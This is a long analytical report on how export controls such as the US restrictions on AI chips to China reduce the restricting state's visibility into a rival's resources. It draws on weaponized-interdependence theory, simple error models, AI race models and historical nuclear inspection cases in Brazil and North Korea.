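# The trade-off between denying a rival resources and keeping visibility into its progress

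## Denying resources, watching a rival, and the US chip controls on China

A state can try to slow a rival down by cutting off something the rival needs, such as uranium, oil, machine tools or computer chips, but it often loses information about the rival by doing so. While the trade continues, the supplier has invoices, licence applications and sometimes a right to inspect, from which it can work out a fair part of what the rival has. Once the trade stops, it may have to guess. The United States has faced this problem since 2022 as it has tried, with varying strictness, to keep the specialised chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) out of China.

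In early 2025 the American company Nvidia, the largest seller of these chips, was selling Chinese customers the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with US rules. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for these sales. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter before the new requirement, and another $2.5 billion worth that it could not ship. An outsider can estimate the number of chips sold by dividing the first figure by the H20's price. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to the research organisation's chip-sales database, puts that price at $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. Chinese customers therefore bought roughly 350,000 to 460,000 H20s in about ten weeks.

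Nobody publishes an equivalent figure for chips that reach China against the rules, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases its estimate on indictments and investigative reporting, with an allowance for undetected smuggling. The high end of its range is more than five times the low end.

Even for legal sales, Nvidia's accounts allow only a rough estimate of how many chips went to China. Nvidia sorts its revenue by the customer's billing address, and Fortune (2025) reported that products billed to Singapore almost always ship somewhere else. Customers with a Chinese billing address brought in $2.8 billion in the quarter to July 2025, but Fortune (2025) also reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to China that quarter, so the money came from other products. Dividing revenue by price has still produced fairly accurate estimates in one test. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed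 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. Epoch AI had used this method to estimate 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is off by about 8% and 15%. Huang's totals excluded China, so the comparison does not directly test the estimates for China.

### Denial, visibility, channels and substitution

Denial means restricting a rival's access to a resource through export controls, sanctions, embargoes or withdrawal of supply. Visibility is how accurately and promptly the restricting side can estimate the rival's resources and capabilities. Promptness varies by source. Nvidia published its results for the quarter ending 25 October 2026 on 17 November, 23 days later. Epoch AI published its estimate of smuggling through the end of 2025 on 29 April 2026, when some of the smuggled chips had probably been running for two years.

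A channel is one route by which a rival obtains a resource. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, distinguishes four in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, its attempt to count the country's AI chips. Chinese companies can buy foreign chips legally, smuggle them in, buy chips made in China, or use remote access, which means running their work over a network on chips in a data centre abroad. A US rule of November 2026 deals with remote access.

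Substitution is the rival's move from a blocked channel to another. ChinaTalk argues that losing the H20 gave Chinese firms more reason to smuggle, since the H20 had supplied ample computing power for running models. This argument is based on incentives, and nobody has measured the effect directly. Buyers can also substitute openly. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, at a combined sticker price above $35 billion. Such orders leave invoices, so how much a ban reduces visibility depends a good deal on where the buyers go next.

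### Resources, capability and intentions

An analyst watching a rival may want to know its resources, its capability or its intentions, and evidence about one of these can be poor evidence about the others. For AI, resources are mainly chips, and the analyst would want to know how many the rival has, how good they are and whether they are in use. Capability is what the rival's models can do, such as writing software or finding security flaws in it. Intentions are what the rival's leaders mean to do with their chips and models.

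AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) described China as a marginal producer of AI chips, but one whose models scored about level with American ones on standard benchmarks of model quality. That description is now well over a year old, but anyone who had judged Chinese models by the quality of Chinese chips at the time would have been badly wrong. The article also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused. If that is roughly right, even an exact count of chips would have overstated the computing power China was using.

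Intentions are harder to see, though trade sometimes reveals them. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reported that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter. Washington had agreed to let approved Chinese firms buy the H200 and the firms wanted it, but Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. An American official could learn something from this about how much the Chinese government was willing to give up for independence from US technology, but only because Washington had allowed sales that Beijing could refuse.

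A government that tries to hold down China's computing power needs to know roughly how much China has, most immediately to find out whether its controls work. That figure alone doesn't show the controls' effect, because nobody can observe how much China would have had without them. The government also wants to know how far ahead it is. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, from customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A lead in chips may not mean a lead in models, so measuring the lead also requires testing the models.

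The remaining reason is preparation. Officials planning cyber defences need to know what a rival's models can do, how many copies it can run at once, and have some idea of whether it would use them for an attack. They also want to know about planned data centres before they are built. When staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, charted the world's large groups of AI chips, they treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because the data were opaque. They left China out of the chart of planned construction through 2030 because they had too little information.

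### AI chips and how analysts count them

An AI chip is a processor designed to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, which make up most of the work in a modern AI model. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes these chips as the most important physical input to AI and notes that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them. That company, TSMC, manufactures chips designed by Nvidia and others.

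Compute is the computing power available to train and run models. In training, a developer passes large amounts of data through the model and gradually adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Models improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute for training, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. Running the finished model is called inference, and it needs compute for every answer. A country short of chips might therefore train a good model and then struggle to serve it to users. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access for outside software developers, probably because it lacked chips for inference, according to AI Frontiers.

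Since chips differ so much, counting them one by one says little. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the method, which comes to this:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

"8-bit" means that the chip stores each number using eight binary digits. Epoch AI chose this format because AI companies now use it widely. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. An H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100e, so the 350,000 to 460,000 H20s from early 2025 count as roughly 50,000 to 70,000 H100e.

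The H100e scale relies on peak operations per second, a specification-sheet figure that ignores memory capacity, how fast data moves between memory and processor, how quickly chips exchange data with one another, and software quality. The H20 shows the scale's worst fault. Nvidia gave it unusually fast memory, which inference depends on heavily, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at serving a model to users, but on the H100e scale it is worth less than a sixth as much. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that includes memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain compute grew 2.6-fold.

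Analysts also disagree about whether many weak chips can replace fewer strong ones. Huang argued on a podcast in 2026 that they can, because AI work is easy to divide among chips running in parallel. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that a single total is only a partial measure. H100e also does not show whether chips are in use. Epoch AI tries to count the chips a buyer has received, including those not yet installed, and does not explicitly subtract chips that have since worn out.

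Most of these estimates come with a 90% interval, a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For ordinary chip sales, the top of Epoch AI's interval is usually about twice the bottom. For chips smuggled into China through 2025, its interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 660,000, meaning the true value is equally likely to be above or below that number. The interval extends much further above the median than below it, but it is fairly even in proportion, since the top is a bit more than double the median and the bottom is a bit less than half. Estimates made by multiplying several uncertain quantities often have this shape.

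An interval covers only the doubts the estimator thought to include, so it can be too narrow. The top of ChinaTalk's 90% interval for China's total compute is less than three times the bottom, yet ChinaTalk says in the accompanying text that it is confident only to within a factor of ten. The wider range is probably the better one to use.

### The controls from 2019 to November 2026

The current US controls began with the machines that make chips. In 2018, according to AI Frontiers, American officials started pressing the Netherlands to keep the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, to China's leading chipmaker, SMIC. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, put the Chinese technology company Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers needed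 a licence to send it American technology.

The October 2022 rules were aimed at AI itself. Officials had been following the research on scaling laws and reasoned that, if it held up, a country without advanced chips would fall behind. BIS restricted chipmaking tools and AI chips, judging the chips by their arithmetic performance and their network bandwidth, the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. The restrictions covered Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which roughly matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the rules to cover both, with a much stricter limit on arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, and began shipping it in February 2024.

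For most of the first two and a half years of the controls, Chinese companies could legally buy some Nvidia AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia made specifically for China were around 15% of its AI chip sales while they were legal. The rules limited the performance of the chips China could buy rather than the number, and Nvidia's quarterly results regularly included evidence of the purchases.

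The licence requirement of April 2025 closed that channel. In August the Trump administration changed course and said that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 15% of the proceeds. At the end of that month Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the government had still not published a regulation to that effect. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call gives H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter, and attributes the low sales to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

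The US relaxed its controls further for the H200, a far more powerful chip. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the US began to consider licence applications case by case, subject to security conditions. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story, adds that the arrangement put a 25% tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way to China. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers. By then, China was the more reluctant side. According to a July report in the Information, a technology publication, Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in all.

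In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that it was assuming no revenue from data-centre chips in China for the quarter to 25 October. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, the family that includes the H200. This was a little over 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. If Chinese buyers paid the $22,000 to $30,000 that Epoch AI estimates for a Hopper chip in 2025, they bought between 80,000 and 110,000 chips. Sales figures are the best evidence on the legal channel, but the 600,000 H200s warehoused in Hong Kong are more than five times what these figures imply. Some of those chips may date from other quarters or have come through other sellers, but the published reports don't explain the gap.

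On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* (2026) notes that the halt came despite the earlier US approval. Kress did not explain it or say whether it was permanent, so it is unclear whether Washington, Beijing or Nvidia ended the trade. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no such sales, but neither did its August forecast. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had been shipped through intermediaries and indirect routes, though none could say how many.

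## How cutting off supply changes what the supplier can know

Nvidia's sales to China gave the US government both a trade it could restrict and a record of what Chinese companies were buying. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the best-known account of why these two advantages tend to go together. The paper is mostly about banking and the internet, but much of its argument applies to any supplier that customers can't easily avoid.

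### The panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect

Farrell and Newman argue that a few hubs tend to end up handling most of the traffic in a global network, because a newcomer usually gains most by connecting to whichever bank or exchange already has the most connections. Businesses build these hubs to save money, and governments discover later, sometimes after decades, that they have legal authority over one.

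Such a government can demand the information that passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could watch every cell. The government can also shut others out of the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main example of both surveillance and denial is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions were sending more than 6.5 billion messages a year through it. SWIFT resisted sharing its records with governments for much of the 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury subpoenaed them, and SWIFT found it hard to refuse because it kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia. American investigators then used the records to trace how terrorist groups moved their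 money. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. The ban evidently hurt Iran, because its foreign minister later made lifting it a top priority in the nuclear negotiations.

A government needs suitable laws and agencies to be able both to watch other countries and to cut them off. On the internet, the United States collected enormous amounts of data from companies and cables on its own soil but mostly refrained from cutting other countries off. It had few legal tools for making technology companies do that, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests. Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the surveillance in 2013 and caused an uproar, but surveillance alone did not drive most users away, and in 2019 a huge share of the world's data traffic still passed through a handful of American firms.

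Excluding a rival from a network gives states a stronger reason to leave it. Farrell and Newman expect a state to stay only as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and each use of a chokepoint makes staying look riskier to the target and to anyone who fears being next. When Washington barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its suppliers, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Germany's foreign minister suggested that Europe build its own payment channels. Losing allies would probably do the most damage, because European states already control some hubs and could build others. Farrell and Newman mainly worry about the loss of coercive power, but a government that watches a hub also loses information when traffic moves elsewhere.

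In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner agrees that governments can weaken a central position by overusing it, as China did in the long run by withholding rare-earth exports from Japan in a 2010 dispute. But he doubts that targets can leave as easily as they threaten to, and describes Russian, Chinese and European attempts to move away from the dollar as "fitful at best and feeble at worst". He wrote this before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the resulting sanctions. China's own cross-border payment system has since grown to about 4,900 banking institutions, though the dollar still made up about 58% of the world's reported currency reserves in 2024, against about 2% for the renminbi. Drezner also complains that commentators apply the theory to almost everything, including markets with no real hub.

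His scepticism is more reassuring about coercive power than about visibility. If leaving a hub is hard, a government can keep threatening to exclude people from it for a long time. But carrying out the threat removes the target from the hub's records, whether or not the target has a good alternative, just as a disconnected Iranian bank stops sending SWIFT messages on the first day.

### Four routes from denial to lost visibility

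Denial can reduce visibility by at least four routes, and a single ban may open all of them.

A supplier often knows what a rival has because it sold it to them, as with Nvidia's H20 chips. After a ban, the supplier keeps its old invoices and licence applications, but they go out of date as equipment wears out or changes hands. This matters most when nearly all of the rival's equipment came through the blocked channel, because the supplier then loses nearly its whole count. A supplier that provided only a tenth was already relying mostly on other evidence.

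The target may also respond by withdrawing access. Supply relationships often bring inspectors, engineers and joint projects into a country, which usually admits them because it gets something in return. Once the supply stops, the country has less reason to let them stay, and expelling foreigners is one of the easier ways to retaliate. The supplier can then lose information about things it never sold, since an engineer who visits one plant tends to hear about others.

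Substitution into a less visible channel takes longer. Bandyopadhyay and Heywood (2022) studied the cross-border payments of Russian entities sanctioned after February 2022. Banks in their sample reduced payments to these entities but did not stop them, and some of the business moved to transactions through various other jurisdictions. This is good evidence that substitution happens but weaker evidence that it hides anything, because the displaced payments still appeared in bank data. Payments that left the banking system altogether would not have appeared there.

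Finally, the target may hide its successes to avoid further controls. A company that makes a good chip despite a ban would like to tell its customers, but its government may worry that an announcement will bring tighter rules on the machines that made it. This argument rests more on reasoning about incentives than on direct evidence. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers the nearest theoretical support by showing that a state with something to gain by arming, and no agreement to restrain it, will keep itself closed to monitoring. That result concerns weapons, and a sanctioned industry may behave differently. The target also has an incentive to exaggerate its successes, because if it seems to be coping well, it can argue that the ban is pointless. Both incentives give outsiders less reason to believe what the target announces.

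### A simple model of the loss

It is possible to lose visibility and still come out ahead, and some simple arithmetic shows when. A rival's total resource is the sum of what it gets through each channel. An analyst estimates each channel with some error, and the standard deviation measures the typical size of that error. Its square is the variance. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one channel tells you nothing about mistakes in the others, the variances add up:

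variance of the total = variance of channel 1 + variance of channel 2 + …

The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the estimate, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Channel | Before denial | After denial |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchase | 100 (5) | 10 (0.5) |
| Home production | 0 | 30 (9) |
| Smuggling | 0 | 20 (12) |
| Total | 100 (5) | 60 (about 15) |

The last figure, about 15, is the square root of 0.5² + 9² + 12² (225.25). Denial has cut the rival's resource by 40% and tripled the typical error, which has risen from 5% to 25% of the total. Smuggling provides a third of what the rival has but causes nearly two-thirds of the variance, so an intelligence agency with limited staff should probably look there first. Halving the error on smuggling would reduce the overall standard deviation to about 11, whereas halving the error on home production would reduce it only to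 about 13.

Many defence planners prepare for something close to the worst case. Suppose they use the estimate plus two standard deviations, which the true value would exceed only about 2% of the time if errors follow a bell curve. Denial lowers that figure from 110 to 90, so the planners have a smaller worst case to prepare for even though they know much less than before.

This reverses once the standard deviation after denial is above 25, since 60 plus twice 25 is 110. If the other channels stayed the same, the smuggling estimate would need a standard deviation of about 23 around a central figure of 20. That seems extreme but is possible. For a lopsided estimate like Epoch AI's for smuggled chips, the two-standard-deviation rule can also understate the severity of the bad cases.

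The errors may not be independent either. An analyst who underestimates the rival's ingenuity will probably underestimate both home production and smuggling. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviations add instead of the variances, which gives 21.5 and a worst case of 103. That is still below 110, so in this example the planners gain however strongly the errors are correlated. Errors can also offset each other. An analyst who knows roughly how much equipment is running, perhaps from electricity use, but not where it came from, will overcount one channel by about as much as they undercount another, so the total will be more reliable than the estimate for each channel.

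A bigger danger is a channel that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't appear in the sum. If the rival were getting another 20 units by some overlooked route, the true worst case would be back at 110 or higher, and the planners couldn't tell from their figures. Delay adds a further error. If a rival's resources grow by half each year, a six-month-old count will be about 18% too low. Analysts can correct for growth they expect, but not for a sudden jump.

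### Putting a cost on error

Planning for the worst case ignores the harm done by overestimating a rival. In the example, the range within two standard deviations of the estimate runs from 30 to 90 after denial. A government that prepares for 90 when the truth is 30 may waste a lot of money or set off a needless arms race. It may even go to war over weapons that do not exist, as the United States did in Iraq.

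To include this, suppose that each unit in the rival's hands costs the denying state b, and that misjudging the total costs k times the square of the error. Squaring makes one large mistake worse than several small ones, which seems right for military planning. If the estimate is correct on average, the expected squared error is just the variance. Denial therefore pays if:

b × (fall in the mean) > k × (rise in the variance)

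In the example, the mean falls by 40 and the variance rises from 25 to about 225, so denial is worthwhile as long as b is more than about five times k. At the break-even point, misjudging the rival by 10 units does as much harm as letting it have another 20 units. A government worried mostly about long-run economic competition would probably think misjudgment matters less than that and go ahead with the ban. A government that might have to decide quickly whether to launch a preventive attack could reasonably give misjudgment that much weight.

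The formula treats overestimates and underestimates as equally harmful, which they rarely are, and nobody has good values for b and k in any real case. It is still useful for showing what two people disagree about. They may accept the same estimates of how much a ban reduces supply and how much it increases uncertainty about the rival's progress, yet reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how harmful a mistake would be.

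### Germany's cables in 1914

In the invented example, every substitute was harder to observe than licensed trade. Britain's treatment of German telegraph traffic in the First World War shows that substitutes are not always harder to observe than what they replace.

Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the world's commercial communications and had made plans to use it against its enemies. Hours after declaring war on Germany in August 1914, it sent a ship to cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables. Germany then had to send its overseas messages by wireless, which anyone with a suitable receiver could pick up, or over neutral countries' cables, some of which ran through Britain. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used an American diplomatic line that ran through Britain to propose an alliance with Mexico in case the United States entered the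 war. British codebreakers read the telegram. Its publication that March outraged the American public, and the United States declared war on Germany in April.

Germany had anticipated part of the problem. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Heidi Tworek, who argues that it had tried to develop wireless because Britain controlled the cables. Wireless made German communications harder to cut but easier to overhear. Interception would have been worth little if the British hadn't been able to read German codes, or if the Germans had realised that they could.

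So denial raises visibility when the substitute is easier to watch than the channel it replaces. In the model, the new channels must add less variance than the blocked one loses. Cutting licensed purchases from 100 units to 10 removes a variance of 24.75, so visibility would improve only if home production and smuggling had a combined standard deviation just under 5 or lower, but theirs is 15. A ban could improve visibility if it pushes buyers towards a permitted product with proper invoices, or towards renting equipment in a friendly country that keeps good records, but it almost never will if it pushes them towards smuggling.

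### Whether more visibility is always safer

So far this report has treated visibility as good for the state that has it, but Coe and Vaynman give a reason why it can be a problem. They ask why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, given how much money both sides would save. Fear that the other side will cheat is only part of the explanation, because sufficiently thorough inspections would catch cheating. Something must also be stopping states from accepting those inspections. They argue that an inspector who learns enough to catch cheating may also learn enough to help win a war.

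In their model one state can arm in secret while another monitors it and offers a reward for restraint. In each period the secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and everyone can then see the result. If it fails, the monitor still detects the attempt with probability τ. The chance that a cheat comes to light is therefore:

λ + τ(1 − λ)

If λ is 10% and τ is 20%, the chance is 28%, and a state with a lot to gain might well cheat. Better monitoring that raises τ to 80% raises the chance to 82%. For any temptation to cheat, there is a minimum level of monitoring that will keep the state honest. If reaching that level requires inspections, there is also a maximum, above which the monitoring state learns so much about its rival's weaknesses that it would rather attack or outbuild the rival than keep the deal. The two sides can agree only if the minimum is below the maximum.

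The historical evidence fits this reasonably well. Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies and journalists could count in the shipyards. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces, where verification would have required inspections. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors might discover how depleted its stocks of war material were. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The subsequent treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. For one missile factory, American officials had devised a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

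Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and an official who worried about exposure in a memo may have had other reasons for refusing a deal. But the memos show that the worry was real, which helps explain why a country under sanctions might shut inspectors out even when it has nothing to hide. The supplier may then take the refusal as proof of guilt.

It also suggests that sales records are a relatively harmless kind of visibility for the buyer. An invoice shows how many machines a country bought, but not which building they are in or what else is there, and the country can usually accept that. If a ban ends the sales, the supplier may want to replace the records with inspections. Inspections expose much more, so the country will probably demand more in return for allowing them.

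### Knowledge of a rival's progress in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) argues that knowing about rivals' progress can endanger everyone. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes a measure of enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely, and when e is 1, it considers that outcome as bad as a disaster.

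If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or 1 if that is smaller. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it can be careful when its lead is big but has to lower its safety when the race is close.

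The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enmity, skill matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Weaker enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but it requires teams to be ignorant of their own abilities too. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Today's developers know a good deal about what their own systems can do, so losing sight of a rival moves them from the right-hand column to the middle one, which reduces the risk in the first row and raises it in the second. The model also assumes that either all teams can see each other or none can,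 so it doesn't cover a supplier that loses sight of a rival but remains fully visible to it.

Later work supports the more mixed reading. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. In the model, revealing states' capabilities to one another can raise or lower risk, because states that learn they are far apart may compete less, while states that learn they are close may compete harder.

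Another limitation of Armstrong and colleagues' model is that teams choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, while a safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of safety research, advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is high enough, the leader prefers to pause and let safety catch up, even without a treaty. At intermediate levels of risk, firms may settle into either pattern.

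This kind of restraint depends on each side noticing when the other breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh find that if progress stays hidden for a fixed period, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint more tempting to break and harder to sustain. They model companies, but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Much of the disagreement with the earlier model seems to depend on whether the racers can respond to what they learn. Racers who can respond may use the information to hold each other back, while those who can't mostly use it to decide when to take risks.

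### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want visibility for a harsher purpose, which is to deter rivals through the threat of sabotage. They expect that a state that saw a rival heading for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, would try to sabotage the project before it could produce a decisive advantage. The attack might begin with tampering or hacking and could escalate to missile strikes on data centres. They argue that if every government knows this, none will make an open bid for dominance. They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

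The threat works only if a government can learn that a rival's dangerous project exists, tell roughly how advanced it is, and distinguish it from data centres that only run consumer services. Otherwise the government may attack the wrong building or act too late. A rival that expects to stay hidden also has little reason to hold back. Complete ignorance, the safest condition in the race model, would remove the basis for this kind of deterrence.

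Spying may not make up for the loss of sales records. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single unpatched flaw in iPhones or in the workplace chat program Slack would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. That may have been fair in 2025, but companies can improve their security, and chat logs are a poor guide to how many chips a country has. To avoid depending on espionage alone, Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend inspections and other kinds of mutual observation, modelled on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory.

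Coe and Vaynman's argument is hardest to answer here, because a state that opens its data centres to inspectors would be giving details of their layout and power supply to a government that has openly threatened to destroy them. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this tension and suggest that AI systems could carry out the inspections and report only whether a facility complies, though they describe the idea as speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, and the host would still have to reveal where the facility was.

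They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. A supplier can use the gentler inducement of making continued supply conditional on access, but it loses that option if it imposes a complete ban.

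## Inspections that ended when supply or relief was cut off

Nuclear diplomacy has relied on conditional supply since the 1950s. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share American nuclear technology with countries that would use it peacefully, and in 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to spread the technology and check that nobody was using it to make bombs. In North Korea, inspectors clearly lost access because supply was cut off. In Iran, Russia and Brazil, the order of events looks similar, but the cause is harder to establish.

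### The safeguards bargain

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards, and at first they applied only to nuclear goods that one country supplied to another. If the United States sold a country a reactor, inspectors could visit that reactor and track its fuel, but they had no right to see a laboratory the country had built for itself. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to make them and to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. In return, they could expect help with nuclear energy.

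Inspectors care most about two materials, uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope "enrichment" refers to. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can extract it chemically.

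The inspectors weigh and sample these materials, compare the results with the operator's accounts, and leave seals and cameras so they can tell whether anyone has moved anything between visits. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If a camera is off for a year, turning it back on doesn't show what happened in the meantime. Inspectors have to count everything again and rely on the operator's records for the gap.

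A country must allow these IAEA inspections whether or not it receives any benefits, but the agency can't force its way in, and a country can leave the NPT with three months' notice. Some governments have also agreed to extra inspections in exchange for specific benefits, such as oil or an end to sanctions, and these inspections would probably be the first to end when the benefit stops. What the government said at the time, how quickly it acted, and whether it let inspectors back in when the benefit resumed can help show whether the cut-off was the reason.

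### Brazil's parallel programme

Brazil refused to sign the NPT in 1968, so the IAEA could inspect only what Brazil imported. Its first power reactor, Angra 1, came from the American company Westinghouse. In 1974 the United States stopped guaranteeing enriched fuel for new reactors abroad, and the next year Brazil turned to West Germany, which agreed to supply up to eight reactors plus enrichment and reprocessing technology, all of it under safeguards. American officials pressed both countries to drop the enrichment and reprocessing. West Germany kept the contract, but its partners in Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, wouldn't share their centrifuges, so Brazil got an unproven alternative that used enormous amounts of electricity. A 1978 US law barred nuclear exports to countries that didn't open all their facilities to inspection, which put Angra 1's fuel supply in doubt.

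Around 1979 Brazil's military government started a second, secret programme. The navy built centrifuges, while the air force worked on laser enrichment and drilled a deep shaft, suitable for a bomb test, at a base in the Amazon. Because this programme avoided safeguarded imports, the IAEA had no right to inspect it. Inspectors kept their access to the imported reactors, but more and more of Brazil's nuclear work took place at sites they couldn't inspect. American intelligence agencies knew about the programme in outline by the early 1980s. Brazil didn't announce that it could enrich uranium until September 1987.

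American pressure seems to explain why Brazil built centrifuges better than it explains why Brazil kept the work secret. The navy started developing centrifuge technology soon after foreign suppliers withheld it. But Brazil had wanted its own enrichment since the early 1950s, when it tried to buy centrifuges in Germany, and it had rejected full inspection years before the fuel dispute. It also had a military government and a neighboring rival, Argentina, which was building a secret enrichment plant too. Comparing the two countries doesn't settle much about the effect of American pressure, because Argentina had also lost American fuel.

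The secrecy ended without suppliers first easing their restrictions. Brazil returned to civilian rule in 1985, its relations with Argentina improved, and in 1991 the two countries agreed to inspect each other and accept full IAEA safeguards. Denial may still have prolonged the secrecy, since the navy needed some foreign parts and had good reason to expect that an announcement would make them harder to buy.

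### North Korea and the fuel oil

North Korea signed the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in from 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, producing about 90 grams. The IAEA's chemical analysis suggested it had done so more than once. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about past operations.

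Under the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea stopped running its reactor and reprocessing plant and stopped building two larger reactors. In exchange, an international consortium would build North Korea two reactors less suited to making bombs, and the country would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the halted facilities and about 8,000 spent fuel rods stored in sealed cans. Their access was narrow, and North Korea did not have to account for its earlier plutonium until construction of the new reactors was well advanced.

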